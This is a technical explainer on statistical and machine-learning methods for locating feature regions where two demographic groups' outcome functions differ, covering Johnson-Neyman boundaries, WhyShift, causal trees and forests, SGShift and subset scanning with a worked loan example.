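Potthoff's critical value protects against errors at every value of x, including impossible test scores. Liu, Liu and Xu (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects*, describe a band that covers only a chosen range. They re-estimate the gap on many random resamples of the data, then set the band's width so that at least 95% of the resampled curves lie entirely inside it. Their example is an experiment on whether the threat of losing an election makes partisans angrier. With a separate interval at each value of partisan identity, which runs from 0 to 1, the effect is significant above about 0.2. With the wider band, the threshold is about 0.25, so the correction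 makes little difference there.

### What the boundaries mean

The data don't show that the two groups do equally well in the middle of the placement test, between 1.46 and 4.18. At x = 1.5, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.30 to just above zero, so group A could be almost a third of a grade point behind. Even at x = 3, where the estimated lines cross, the data are compatible with a gap of 0.12 in either direction.

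The undecided interval also depends on sample size. With four times as many students and the same two lines, each variance would be a quarter as large and the interval would shrink to about 2.33 to 3.59. Students with a score of 2 would move into the significant region, although their estimated gap would still be −0.10.

To show that two groups are nearly equal, an analyst has to choose a tolerance and find where the whole confidence interval lies within it. With a tolerance of 0.15 grade points, the interval fits only for scores between about 2.8 and 3.3, taking each score separately. With a tolerance of 0.10, no interval fits, because even the narrowest extends 0.12 on either side of the estimate.

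The gap follows a straight line across each boundary, which marks only where the analyst's ability to rule out a gap of zero changes. *int3ract* (Krause, 2026), which describes a software package for the technique, gives an example in which an effect is significant when the other variable is between −1.98 and 1.37, but not on either side. This pattern arises when the interaction coefficient β₃ is not significant. The estimate is most precise in the middle of the data, so the effect can be significant there without good evidence that it is smaller elsewhere. Liu and colleagues note that, in this model, testing whether the effect differs between two values of x is the same as testing β₃. In the grades example, β₃ is five standard errors from zero, so the gap clearly varies with the test score, provided that the lines are straight.

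### Regions in two features

With two features, the gap becomes δ₀ + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂, and the boundary is a curve instead of a pair of points. The condition for significance is quadratic in both features, so the curve is usually a hyperbola or an ellipse. The curve is a hyperbola if there is clear evidence that the gap varies with the features. The undecided area then lies between the two branches, and the gap has opposite signs on either side of it. Without such evidence, any significant region is the inside of an ellipse.

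The simultaneous critical value rises to 7.81 because the gap now depends on three coefficients. Without the correction, two groups with identical outcome functions would appear to differ somewhere about 28% of the time.

In this version, each feature still changes the gap by a fixed amount, whatever the value of the other. The model therefore can't represent the pattern in the loan data, where the gap is 0.20 for borrowers with high income and short tenure and zero for everyone else. A least-squares fit that lets the gap depend on income and on tenure, but not on their combination, gives a gap of 0.16 for borrowers with high income and short tenure. It also gives false gaps of 0.06 for low income with short tenure, 0.06 for high income with long tenure, and −0.04 for low income with long tenure.

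Adding the product of group, income and tenure fixes this. With high income and long tenure coded as 1, the gap is 0.20 × income − 0.20 × income × tenure, which equals 0.20 when income is high and tenure is short, and zero otherwise. Krause's package handles such products for continuous features. It draws the estimated gap as a heatmap over the two features and hatches the parts where the gap is not significant. It also holds one feature fixed and solves for the boundaries along the other, as in the original one-feature problem.

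### When the lines should be curves

The technique can find large, highly significant gaps between groups that have exactly the same outcome function. Suppose the average outcome is x² in both groups, with group A spread evenly between x = 2 and x = 6 and group B between 0 and 4. The best-fitting straight line has a slope of 8 for group A and 4 for group B, because group A's members are on a steeper part of the curve. The estimated gap (A minus B) is 4x − 12, so group A appears to be 4 units behind at x = 2 and 4 units ahead at x = 4, although the true gap is zero everywhere. Covariate shift therefore looks like outcome shift, and more data would make the false gaps more significant.

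Simonsohn (2024), in *Interacting With Curves*, warns that in realistic situations the false-positive rate for interactions can reach 100%, and that estimated effects can have the wrong sign. These errors arise when the features are correlated and at least one has a curved relation with the outcome. In the example above, the group label is one of the correlated features.

One check, recommended by Liu and colleagues, is to divide the feature's range into bins and estimate the gap separately in each. In a study of elections, this check reveals a curved gap. The study's linear model implied that the effect of holding presidential and legislative elections close together rose steadily with the number of presidential candidates. In the binned estimates, the effect was small and negative for up to three candidates, significantly negative for three to four, and near zero above four.

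On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn objects that binning can preserve the bias, because straight lines are still fitted within each bin. In several of his simulations, more than 70% of the interactions tested with binning were false positives. In his main example, the variable whose effect is being estimated has a curved relation to the outcome, but the bins divide a different variable. A group label can't have a curve, so the objection has less force when an analyst bins the curved feature itself. In the x² example, using only people with x between 2 and 4 removes the false gap, because both groups are spread evenly over that range. The bias can remain if the curve is in income but the analyst bins by job tenure. Simonsohn recommends models that estimate the shape of each relation from the data.

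A straight line can be a poor fit for yes-or-no outcomes such as repayment, because a probability has to level off before it reaches 1. *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification* (Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues, 2022) links false interactions to models that don't suit the outcome's distribution. An analyst can use logistic regression instead, but the straight line then describes a difference in log-odds rather than in repayment rates.

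### Regions beyond the data

A regression line extends beyond the data, so solving the quadratic can give a boundary where one or both groups have no members. Liu and colleagues re-examine a study of whether approval by the UN Security Council increases public support for US foreign policy. The study found a positive effect when American preferences were far from the Council's. But it had almost no observations at the far end of the scale, and six cases with UN approval, all within a narrow range, accounted for nearly all of the slope.

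Restricting the data can also confirm a finding. Liu and colleagues reanalyse a comparison of how often US Congress members inside and outside the president's party mention the president in speeches. Those outside the party mention the president more, and the gap narrows in districts where the president is more popular. Few districts at either extreme of presidential popularity elect members of both parties, so the estimates there depend heavily on the assumption of a straight-line relationship. After the researchers removed cases with poor overlap between the parties, a linear model and a more flexible one both still showed the gap narrowing.

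Current software gives some of the information needed to spot these problems. The R function that Long documents in *Calculate Johnson-Neyman intervals for 2-way interactions* prints the two boundaries and the observed range of the feature. In its example with data on US states, the association between murder rates and income is significant when illiteracy is below 0.80% or above 2.67%. The highest observed illiteracy rate is 2.80%, so the upper region covers very little of the observed range. Krause's package also gives the share of observations in each region and marks the parts that lie beyond the data.

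By default, both programs test one value of x at a time. Long's function has options to limit false discoveries and to use a different critical value. Setting that value to 2.45, the square root of 5.99, gives Potthoff's region for a large sample.

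## Can regions be found by fitting a flexible model to each group?

Straight lines can create false gaps when the true relationship is curved, as in the x² example. Machine-learning models can learn curves and interactions from the data, so an analyst could fit one to each group and look for the people on whom the two models disagree. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into an algorithm in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. Other researchers call the algorithm WhyShift, after the collection of datasets in the same paper.

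Liu and colleagues compared places, such as California and Puerto Rico. To compare demographic groups with their algorithm, an analyst has to replace the state with the group attribute and remove that attribute from the features.

### The WhyShift procedure

The analyst first trains a classifier to predict a person's group from their features, without using the outcome. In the loan data, a borrower with low income and short tenure has an 80% chance of belonging to group B, because 400 of the 500 borrowers in that cell do.

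In the second step, each person gets a weight equal to the predicted probability of belonging to the other group. A group A borrower in that cell gets a weight of 0.8, and a group B borrower gets 0.2. (If the two samples differ in size, a correction keeps the weights from depending on how many people the analyst sampled from each group.)

| Income / tenure | Group A: people × weight | Group B: people × weight | Share of total weight | Conditional gap |
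|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low / short | 100 × 0.8 = 80 | 400 × 0.2 = 80 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Low / long | 200 × 0.6 = 120 | 300 × 0.4 = 120 | 0.3 | 0 |
| High / short | 300 × 0.4 = 120 | 200 × 0.6 = 120 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| High / long | 400 × 0.2 = 80 | 100 × 0.8 = 80 | 0.2 | 0 |

The two groups now have the same distribution of features, so the covariate shift is gone. Group A's weighted repayment rate is 0.75 and group B's is 0.69. The difference of 0.06 is the average conditional gap (0.3 × 0.20), whereas the raw gap was 0.14.

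If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of group A and group B with features x, the weighted samples both follow the *shared distribution*

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

This is large only where both groups are common. Cai and colleagues based it on weights from medical statistics that emphasize patients who could plausibly have been either treated or untreated. For two groups of equal size, the expected conditional covariance weights people in the same way. Over all borrowers, this covariance is 0.012, and dividing it by its average weight, 0.2, gives 0.06 again.

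Using the smaller of p(x) and q(x) as the shared distribution instead gives an average gap of 0.067. Another option is to keep only the feature values where the rarer group's share is at least some fraction of the other's, and to weight those by p(x) + q(x). The average gap is then 0.10 with a fraction of one half and 0.05 with one fifth. The choice of distribution changes the average but not the gap in any cell, and Cai and colleagues found that it made little difference to their conclusions in practice.

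In the third step, the analyst fits an outcome model to each weighted sample. Liu and colleagues used XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Each tree divides people by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features and makes one prediction for each final subset, or *leaf*.

The last step is to fit a single shallow tree to the absolute difference between the two models' predictions, using everyone's weights. The fitting algorithm selects each question to minimise squared error, which is equivalent to making the average disagreement on the two sides as unequal as possible. With accurate models of the loan data, the first question could be about either income or tenure, which are equally good. If the tree splits on income first, the average disagreement is 0.12 among high earners and 0 among low earners. A second question, about tenure, isolates the cell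 with the gap of 0.20.

The method returns every leaf where the predicted disagreement reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.10, a tree with two levels of questions finds the right cell, but a tree with one question returns either all high earners or everyone with short tenure.

Like squaring, taking absolute values stops gaps of opposite sign from cancelling but turns noise into disagreement.

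### The region between California and Puerto Rico

Liu and colleagues looked for people whose chance of earning more than $50,000 differed between California and Puerto Rico, given the same census features. They had 20,000 records from California and 4,000 from Puerto Rico. The region they found consists of college-educated women aged 31 or over who work about 35 to 49 hours a week in management, business, finance, law, education or entertainment.

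Replacing XGBoost with a neural network changed the region. The new region contains college-educated women aged 39 or over who work at least 36 hours a week, whatever their occupation. A 35-year-old teacher working 40 hours a week is only in the XGBoost region, while a 50-year-old nurse with the same hours is only in the neural network region. Both regions include older professional women, but their boundaries depend on the model.

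Liu and colleagues describe the analysis as a heuristic illustration and use the region mainly to decide where to collect more data. The example also compares two very different economies. Models transferred much better between the demographic groups they examined than between these economies. If an analyst compared women and men, sex would no longer be a feature, so neither region could appear in the same form.

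### Treating the group attribute like a treatment

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they look for patients who benefit most from a drug. The *treatment effect* is the difference between the outcomes a patient would have with and without the drug. No one observes both, so researchers compare treated and untreated patients with the same features. If the group attribute takes the place of the treatment, the same calculation estimates the conditional gap.

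Like the earlier scores, the result isn't a causal effect. Athey and Imbens assume that nothing unrecorded influences both the treatment and the outcome, and that the treatment doesn't affect the features. When the "treatment" is race or gender, income and job tenure may violate the second assumption, because employers may have treated the groups differently.

The *virtual twins* method from medicine closely resembles the last two steps of WhyShift. It predicts each patient's outcome with and without treatment, subtracts one prediction from the other, and fits a tree to the differences. *Using machine learning to advance disparities research* applies this method with race in place of treatment. The researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, on 20% of the data to predict whether a client would wait a day or more for opioid treatment. For each remaining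 client, they calculated the predicted probability of waiting as an African American client and as a White client. They then fitted a tree to the differences between these probabilities. They interpret each difference as the extra probability of waiting due only to race, which would be correct only if the data included every other relevant difference between the clients.

Here one model covers both races, with race as an input. *Use of machine learning to examine disparities* applies the method to the completion of substance use treatment. It tried four types of model and chose a random forest because it predicted completion best. But a model can predict outcomes well and still miss a gap. In the loan data, a perfect model with the group label has an average squared error of 0.183. The best possible model without the label shows no gap anywhere, yet its error is only 0.185.

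### Causal trees

Athey and Imbens's *causal trees* search for differences in the effect itself, without first modelling the outcome. Adapted to two groups, the estimate in each leaf is simply group A's average outcome minus group B's. An ordinary regression tree minimises its squared error by making its predictions vary as much as possible between leaves. A causal tree applies the same principle to the estimated gaps, with a penalty for noise. It chooses splits to maximise

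(1/N) Σ gap(Xᵢ)² − (2/N) Σ [S²_A/r + S²_B/(1 − r)]

The first sum is over the N people in the training data, and gap(Xᵢ) is the estimated gap in person i's leaf. The second sum is over the leaves. S²_A and S²_B are the variances of the outcome in each group within the leaf, and r is group A's share of the whole sample. The penalty has a factor of 2 because noise inflates the squared gaps in the training data and will also make the gaps less precise when the analyst estimates them again on a second sample of the same size.

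This works in a randomised experiment, where treated and untreated patients have similar features. Demographic groups usually differ in their features, and the unadjusted criterion fails on the loan data. The table shows the average squared gap for several ways of dividing the borrowers, calculated from the true repayment rates without the penalty.

| Division | Raw gaps | Gaps after weighting |
|---|---|---|
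| None | 0.0196 | 0.0025 |
| By income | 0.0126 | 0.0050 |
| By tenure | 0.0147 | 0.0050 |
| Into all four cells | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

With raw gaps, the score is highest when the tree doesn't divide the borrowers at all. The overall gap of 0.14 is large mostly because of covariate shift, and dividing the borrowers removes some of that shift, which lowers the score. For data without random assignment, Athey and Imbens recommend weighting each person by the inverse of the probability of being in their own group, so that both groups in a leaf have the same distribution of features. With these weights, the score rises with each useful split, and the tree finds the right cell.

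A split in a causal tree doesn't always mean that the gap changes there. If a feature affects the outcome equally in both groups, splitting on it can make the estimates more precise, so the criterion may favour the split even though the gap is the same on both sides. Trees that split only to predict the outcome are more prone to this. In Athey and Imbens's simulations, the squared error of such trees for the treatment effect was 1.5 to 2.1 times that of causal trees.

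Sampling noise can also produce false splits. When a tree splits on income, moving the cut point past one borrower changes the average of that borrower's group but not the other's, so the estimated gap can jump. With many possible cut points, some will look good by chance. Athey and Imbens therefore sort each group into small buckets and move the cut point past one bucket from each group at a time. They also require at least 25 people from each group in every leaf.

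### Why separate data estimate the leaves

A search picks out regions partly because their gaps happen to be large in the sample. Suppose ten regions each contain 20 borrowers from each group, and everyone repays with probability 0.70. The region where group A is furthest ahead will show a gap of about 0.22 on average, although the true gap is zero. In a second sample, the expected gap in that region is zero.

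Athey and Imbens therefore divide the data at random into two halves, using one to build the tree and the other to estimate the gap in each leaf. They call such a tree *honest*. Ordinary confidence intervals are valid because the second half isn't used to choose the leaves. In their simulations, 90% intervals from honest causal trees contained the true effect 89% to 90% of the time, compared with 80% to 85% when the same data were used to build the tree and estimate the effects.

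However, splitting the data leaves less for each step. Trees that used all 1,000 observations for both steps had 7% to 24% less squared error than honest trees that used 500 for each. Someone who only wants the most accurate prediction of the gap may prefer to use all the data twice, but the valid interval seems worth the lost accuracy if the goal is to report that a particular region has a gap.

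Honest estimation doesn't remove covariate shift. If a tree grouped borrowers with long tenure into a leaf, estimating the gap there on a second sample would still give the false value of 0.083. The analyst still has to adjust for features within the leaf.

The opioid study also used a separate second sample to supply the clients for the tree. But the differences in waiting came from the model trained on the first sample, so errors in that model would carry over into the tree. Comparing the actual waits of African American and White clients in each leaf, adjusted for their features, would be a more independent check.

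### Causal forests

A small change in the data can change a single tree considerably. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (Wager and Athey, 2015) averages many causal trees, each built on a random subsample. Each tree uses half of its subsample to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the effects. The halves change from tree to tree, so everyone's data contribute to both steps somewhere in the forest.

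Wager and Athey's trees have many more leaves than the single trees of Athey and Imbens, and each leaf can contain as few as one person from each group. People in such a small leaf have similar features, so the method doesn't need to weight them. Wager and Athey also describe a version that chooses splits only to predict who receives treatment. With demographic groups, this version would divide people by how likely they are to belong to group A, which reduces covariate shift but doesn't look for places where the gap is large.

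Wager and Athey prove that, in large samples, a causal forest's estimate at a given x follows a normal distribution centred on the true effect, and they give a way to estimate its variance. The result requires overlap at every x and outcome functions without sudden jumps. The loan data meet the second condition only because the features have separate levels. A rule such as "loans become riskier exactly at age 25" would violate it. *Significance-First Splitting* (2026) cautions that errors from limited tree depth can exceed the variation that the variance formula captures.

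A forest estimates the gap for each person but doesn't define a region, because averaging the trees removes the sharp boundaries that make a single tree easy to read. To get a rule that defines regions, an analyst can fit a shallow tree to the forest's estimates, as in the last step of WhyShift, and then estimate the gap in each of the shallow tree's leaves on data not used to fit the forest.

### When the errors of two models add up

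The main objection to fitting a model to each group is that subtracting one model from the other combines their errors. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) point out in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* that the difference can then have a structure that the true gap doesn't have.

For example, suppose borrowers repay at a rate of 0.60 with short tenure and 0.90 with long tenure, in both groups. Group A is large and evenly divided by tenure, so its model learns both rates. Group B is small, and 80% of its members have long tenure. To avoid overfitting, its model pulls each estimate halfway towards the group's average of 0.84, giving 0.72 and 0.87. The two models' estimates differ by 0.12 for short tenure and 0.03 for long tenure. A shallow tree would pick out short tenure as the region with the largest difference, although the true rates are the same in both groups.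 Reweighting to the shared distribution changes the differences to about 0.10 and 0.05, so the false region remains.

These errors shrink as both samples grow, so the objection is most serious when one group is small. In experiments with 100 to 300 additional records from Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues found that boosted trees easily overfitted the small sample, so they used random forests to identify the region instead.

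They also suggest a version that doesn't need a model for the smaller group. It fits a model f to the larger group, measures the absolute error |Y − f(X)| for each member of the smaller group, and searches for regions where this error is large. For yes-or-no outcomes, this can find the wrong region. If f gives group A's true repayment rates, the average absolute error for group B is 0.44 in the high-income, short-tenure cell, where the gap is 0.20. But it is 0.48 in the low-income, short-tenure cell, where there is no gap but repayment is harder to predict. Averaging the signed error Y − f(X) would solve this problem, because that average is −0.20 in the high-income, short-tenure cell and zero in all the others.

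### Correcting one group's model

SGShift, the method that Lyu and colleagues propose, also keeps one group's model fixed and retains the sign. It learns a correction that makes the model fit the other group. With group A's model h held fixed, the model for group B is

g(E[Y | X, group B]) = h(X) + δ₁φ₁(X) + δ₂φ₂(X) + …

The function g sets the scale, which for a yes-or-no outcome is usually the log-odds, and h is on the same scale. The φ's are functions of the features that the analyst chooses in advance. By default they are the features themselves, but they can include products such as income × tenure. The method chooses the coefficients to minimise

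average loss in group B + λ(|δ₁| + |δ₂| + …)

The loss measures how poorly the corrected model fits group B's outcomes. The penalty, with strength λ, sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The remaining features are those whose relationship with the outcome appears to differ between the groups.

In the loan data, the log-odds of repayment in the high-income, short-tenure cell are 1.39 for group A and 0.41 for group B. With high income and long tenure coded as 1, the exact correction is −0.98 × income + 0.98 × income × tenure, which equals −0.98 in that cell and zero in the others. Without the product term, SGShift couldn't represent this pattern, for the same reason that the linear model in two features couldn't.

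The advantage is that only the difference between the groups has to be simple. Group A's outcome function can have any shape that h captures. Lyu and colleagues prove that if h is accurate and *a* of the correction's K candidate terms have nonzero coefficients, then under standard conditions the squared error of the estimated coefficients is at most proportional to *a* × log(K)/n, where n is the number of people in group B. Increasing the number of candidate terms from 10 to 1,000 only triples this bound.

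If h is inaccurate, its errors can look like a difference between the groups. A version called SGShift-A adds a second correction that applies to both groups, with a smaller penalty, to absorb errors that they share. This correction can't absorb an error that affects only group B's part of the feature space. Another version, SGShift-K, compares each feature with a synthetic copy (a *knockoff*) that has the same correlations with the other features but no additional information about the outcome. SGShift-K limits false discoveries by keeping a feature only if that feature is clearly more useful than its copy.

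### How SGShift compares with WhyShift

Lyu and colleagues tested the methods on health data with differences they had introduced themselves. They took three datasets, generated new outcomes from a fitted model, and changed how randomly chosen features affected the outcome in one of two populations. The pairs of populations were patients admitted through an emergency room and those admitted otherwise, COVID-19 patients before and after the Omicron variant appeared, and critically ill patients who survived and those who died in hospital. Each method then ranked the features by how strongly they seemed to have shifted.

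The table gives the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a shifted feature above an unshifted one. A random ranking would score 0.5. The results cover the 12 of 16 combinations per dataset in which the method used a different type of model from the one that generated the outcomes. "Two-model regression" fits a model to each population and applies sparse regression to the difference.

| Data | Features shifted | WhyShift | Two-model regression | SGShift | SGShift-K |
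|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes readmission | Few | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| COVID-19 hospitalisation | Few | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Costs of critical illness | Few | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Diabetes readmission | Most | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| COVID-19 hospitalisation | Most | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Costs of critical illness | Most | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

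Comparing SGShift with two-model regression is the best test of the objection, because both use sparse regression and differ mainly in that two-model regression subtracts one fitted model from the other. SGShift did better in five of the six rows, by 0.06 to 0.15, so avoiding the subtraction does seem to help.

The comparison with WhyShift is less fair. WhyShift looks for regions, but the benchmark scored only the features its tree used. A tree that found the right region with one question would get no credit for locating it and could miss other shifted features. The planted differences also suited SGShift, since Lyu and colleagues added them on the scale it models. SGShift-K kept its lead when the shifts involved interactions between features, scoring 0.87 to 0.92 against 0.73 for WhyShift, but this test also scored features instead of regions.

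SGShift-K can work with small samples. In the critical illness data, it identified more than half of the shifted features from 100 people in the second population and more than 85% from 500, while wrongly selecting 5% of the unshifted features. Formal control of false discoveries made its selection stricter. When few features had shifted and the model types differed, at most 5% of its selections were false on average. Under the same conditions, it found 91% of the shifted features in the critical illness data but only 21% in the diabetes data.

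Lyu and colleagues also applied SGShift to the real outcomes. In the three health datasets, a correction that used less than a third of the features, and sometimes only one, recovered 90% of the accuracy lost in the second population. Reweighting to adjust for covariate shift recovered at most 15%. In each of 87 pairs of US states where an income model performed worse in the second state, SGShift recovered the loss with fewer than half of the features. A small correction can therefore be enough for prediction, but it could be approximating a more complicated difference, especially when features are correlated.

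In the COVID-19 data, SGShift-K ranked respiratory failure highest among the features. Respiratory failure was less strongly associated with hospitalisation after Omicron appeared, which fits other evidence that this variant caused less severe lung disease.

### Lupus in European and Asian patients

One of Lyu and colleagues' examples already compares demographic groups. They used gene activity in B cells, a type of immune cell, from 149 people of European ancestry and 107 of Asian ancestry. Both groups included healthy people and people with lupus. They trained an XGBoost model on the European group to predict who had lupus from the 1,000 most variable genes. Its AUC, here the probability of ranking a person with lupus above a healthy person, was 1.0 in the European group and 0.84 in the Asian group.

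SGShift-K attributed the difference to six genes: AC012309.5, AC074212.5, AP001059.5, CTD-2561B21.11, ERRFI1 and RP11-666A1.5. All six had negative coefficients, so higher activity raised the predicted risk of lupus less, or lowered it more, in the Asian group than the European model implied.

The drop from 1.0 to 0.84 is weak evidence of an outcome shift. With 1,000 genes and 149 people, a flexible model can separate its own training data perfectly even if most of what it has learned is noise. Lyu and colleagues don't say whether they measured the 1.0 on people left out of training. If they didn't, the model might have scored well below 1.0 on new European patients too.

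The biological evidence is suggestive but indirect. Earlier research found that two of the six genes differ in activity between the ancestries, and linked the other four to genetic variants common in Europeans and rare in East Asians. A difference in a gene's average activity is covariate shift, and doesn't show that the same level of activity goes with a different risk of lupus. Lyu and colleagues caution that SGShift detects differences in prediction and isn't designed to identify causes.

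### Features and regions

The six genes also don't form a region. SGShift identifies the features involved in a difference but not the values at which it occurs. In the loan data, a correct answer would be "income and tenure", but a lender couldn't tell from this that the gap is confined to people with high income and short tenure.

With only two features, the lender could work out the region from the coefficients. With more, the lender could fit a causal tree using only the features that SGShift selected, then estimate the gap in each leaf on new data. The lender could also make each φ an indicator of a region, such as a variable equal to 1 for people with high income and short tenure and 0 for everyone else. A single coefficient of −0.98 would then describe the whole difference between the groups. But the lender would have to list the candidate regions in advance, and their number grows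 rapidly with the number of features. With ten two-level features, there are 59,048 rules that fix the value of at least one feature.

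## Can an algorithm search for the region directly?

With ten or twenty features, an analyst can't score every possible region. A tree avoids this by making one split after another, but *Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (McFowland, Somanchi and Neill, 2018) argues that a tree can miss a small region. A tree chooses splits that improve the estimates for the whole population, so an early split may cut through the region, and the leaves then average the region's gap with smaller gaps around it. The paper recommends searching directly for the most strongly affected region, without trying to estimate the gap accurately everywhere else.

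### Multiplying residuals by group membership

Lim and colleagues turn the search into an ordinary prediction problem. Adapted to two demographic groups, their method has four steps:

1. Fit a pooled model of the outcome.
2. Subtract each person's prediction from their outcome, and multiply the result by G, which is 1 for group A and 0 for group B.
3. Fit a second model that predicts this product from the features.
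4. Keep the people with the highest predicted products, up to a chosen share β of the population.

Among people with the same features, the average product is the conditional covariance between outcome and group. In the high-income, short-tenure cell of the loan data, where the pooled prediction is 0.72, a group A borrower who repays has a product of 0.28, one who defaults has −0.72, and every group B borrower has 0. The average is 0.048, as before, and it is 0 in every other cell. The method returns exactly the right cell when β = 0.25, but when β = 0.5 it has to add 500 borrowers from cells with no gap between the groups.

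The original algorithm also has to sort many decision-makers into two groups. It puts those with positive average residuals in one group, finds a region, regroups the decision-makers by their residuals inside that region, and repeats until the region stops changing. With demographic groups, one pass is enough. The analyst should also look at the lowest predicted products, where group B has the higher outcomes.

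Lim and colleagues tested the algorithm by planting a region in data on predictions of reoffending. Online participants had read short descriptions of real Florida defendants and predicted who would reoffend. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to these predictions and used it to generate decisions for artificial decision-makers. Half of them followed the fitted model everywhere. The other half predicted reoffending more often in drug possession cases (87% of the time instead of 60%), which made up 22% of the data. In a second version, the researchers planted the difference among people aged 35 or under with misdemeanour charges.

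The algorithm recovered both regions more accurately than the alternatives, especially when there were many decision-makers. The alternatives had to learn how each decision-maker decided, and because the total number of cases stayed fixed, adding decision-makers left fewer cases for each. This advantage matters much less with two large demographic groups. The researchers also assigned cases to decision-makers at random, so the test had no covariate shift.

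The algorithm found a medically plausible region in real data on the first prescriptions for 3,576 Americans with type 2 diabetes, with 176 medical practices as the decision-makers. Most guidelines favour the drug metformin, so the outcome was whether a patient received something else. With β = 0.25, the region had two parts: patients with an eGFR (a measure of kidney function) below 71.5, and patients with an eGFR above 98.5 and a creatinine level above 0.815. Disagreement in the first part is unsurprising because doctors have traditionally avoided metformin when the kidneys work poorly, and there was little guidance on the most serious cases, but the second part has no such obvious explanation.

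The region scored 0.092 on patients held out from training, while random regions of the same size averaged 0.051. Random regions score above zero partly because the algorithm chooses the grouping of practices that gives the highest score, so chance differences between practices add up. Using two fixed groups would largely avoid this. The region's boundaries were only moderately stable. When the researchers varied which patients they trained on, 461 patients fell in the region in two or three of the training sets, and 309 of them still fell in it when they were left out of training.

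Errors in the pooled model are a more serious problem. Where its predictions are too low, residuals tend to be positive for everyone, including group A, and the method wrongly counts this as a gap. Lim and colleagues tried several pooled models. In the region found with logistic regression, 24.8% of patients received another drug, but the model predicted 18.4%. In the region found with a random forest, 23.4% did and the model predicted 22.3%, which is one reason they chose the random forest.

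With two groups, an analyst can reduce this problem by multiplying the residual by G minus group A's share of people with the same features, instead of by G alone. An error in the pooled model then averages out across the two groups if the shares are accurate. For borrowers with long tenure, this removes the false covariance of 0.02 caused by leaving income out of the pooled model.

*Multi-Differential Fairness Auditor for Black Box Classifiers* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2019) describes a related method for two groups that doesn't need a pooled model. The method weights people so that both groups have the same distribution of features, codes group and outcome as +1 or −1, and trains a classifier to predict where the two codes match. In the loan cell, the codes match for the 80% of group A who repay and the 40% of group B who default, or 60% of the weighted borrowers. Where there is no gap, the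 codes match for 50%.

Adding people without a gap to a region that has one doesn't change how well this classifier fits. Gitiaux and Rangwala therefore gradually increase the weight on people whose codes don't match, which removes people without a gap from the region. They stop before the region falls below a minimum size. They designed the method for a classifier's outputs. In risk scores for Florida defendants, they found that African-American defendants with little criminal history were three times as likely as similar defendants of other races to get a high-risk score for violent reoffending. To study outcome functions, an analyst would have to replace the scores with actual outcomes.

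### Scanning for unexpected outcomes

Subset scanning comes from research on detecting anomalies. The analyst gives everyone an expected probability of the outcome and looks for the region where the actual outcomes depart from it most. In *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, the score of a region is

max over q of [ log q × Σ yᵢ − Σ log(1 − pᵢ + q·pᵢ) ]

Here pᵢ is person i's expected probability, yᵢ is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 otherwise, and q is a factor that multiplies everyone's expected odds. To compare two groups' outcome functions, we again take the expected probabilities from group A and the outcomes from group B.

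In the high-income, short-tenure cell, where the expected repayment probability is 0.80, 120 of group B's 200 borrowers repay. The best q is 0.375, which gives the earlier score of 120 × log 0.375 + 200 × log 2 = 20.9.

*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) uses group A to calculate the expected probabilities for group B. The method first estimates each person's probability of belonging to group B from their features. Each member of group A then gets a weight equal to their odds of belonging to group B. In the loan data, the 100 group A borrowers with low income and short tenure each get a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so together they count as 400 people, as many as group B has in that cell. A model fitted to the weighted group A then gives an expected probability for every member of group B, and the scan runs on group B alone.

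Boxer and colleagues built this method to audit classifiers, and the version that examines outcomes also holds the classifier's prediction fixed. An analyst comparing outcome functions should leave the prediction out, because otherwise the scan won't count a gap that the classifier already predicts. In one simulation, the researchers changed both the true and the predicted odds for one group in a planted region. The scan that held the predicted probability fixed was largely unaffected, although the outcome functions differed there.

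### How the scan avoids listing every region

A scan describes a region by a set of allowed values for each feature, so the analyst has to divide continuous features into bins first. Even four features with five values each give 31⁴ regions, or almost a million.

The search is fast because, for a fixed q, the score is a sum over people. Each value of a feature therefore adds to the score or subtracts from it independently of the others, and the best set contains exactly the values that add to it. As q changes, each value switches between adding and subtracting at most twice. If a feature has n values, these switches divide the range of q into at most 2n − 1 intervals, each with one best set. The algorithm scores those sets and keeps the one with the highest score. For a feature with ten values, it checks at most 19 sets instead of 1,023.

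With several features, the algorithm optimises one at a time while holding the others fixed. In the loan data, group B as a whole scores 3.9. If the algorithm starts with income, it keeps only high earners, which raises the score to 16.6. It then keeps only those with short tenure, which raises the score to 20.9. If it starts with tenure instead, the score is 6.1 after the first step, and the algorithm reaches the same cell.

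This procedure can stop at a region that no change to a single feature would improve, even when a better region exists. The researchers therefore repeat it from many random starting points. To favour simpler rules, they can also subtract a penalty for each value in the rule, with no penalty for a feature whose values are all allowed.

### What scans have found

*Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* compares the scan with a sparse regression on the residuals. Each test multiplied the odds of the outcome by about 4.5 for 100 people. The regression detected the change more often when all 100 shared one combination of two or three features, but when they were spread over several related combinations, the scan detected it about 60% of the time and the regression about 25%. When they were spread over eight combinations of three features, the scan's region contained 75% of them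 on average, compared with 35% for the regression. Scans are therefore most useful for a region that covers several neighbouring cells, each with too few people to stand out alone.

Boxer and colleagues planted differences in random regions of one group and compared their scan with two other methods for auditing classifiers. When they lowered the true odds of the outcome in a region, the scans that examined outcomes recovered that region most accurately. The other methods came close only when the difference affected nearly the whole group.

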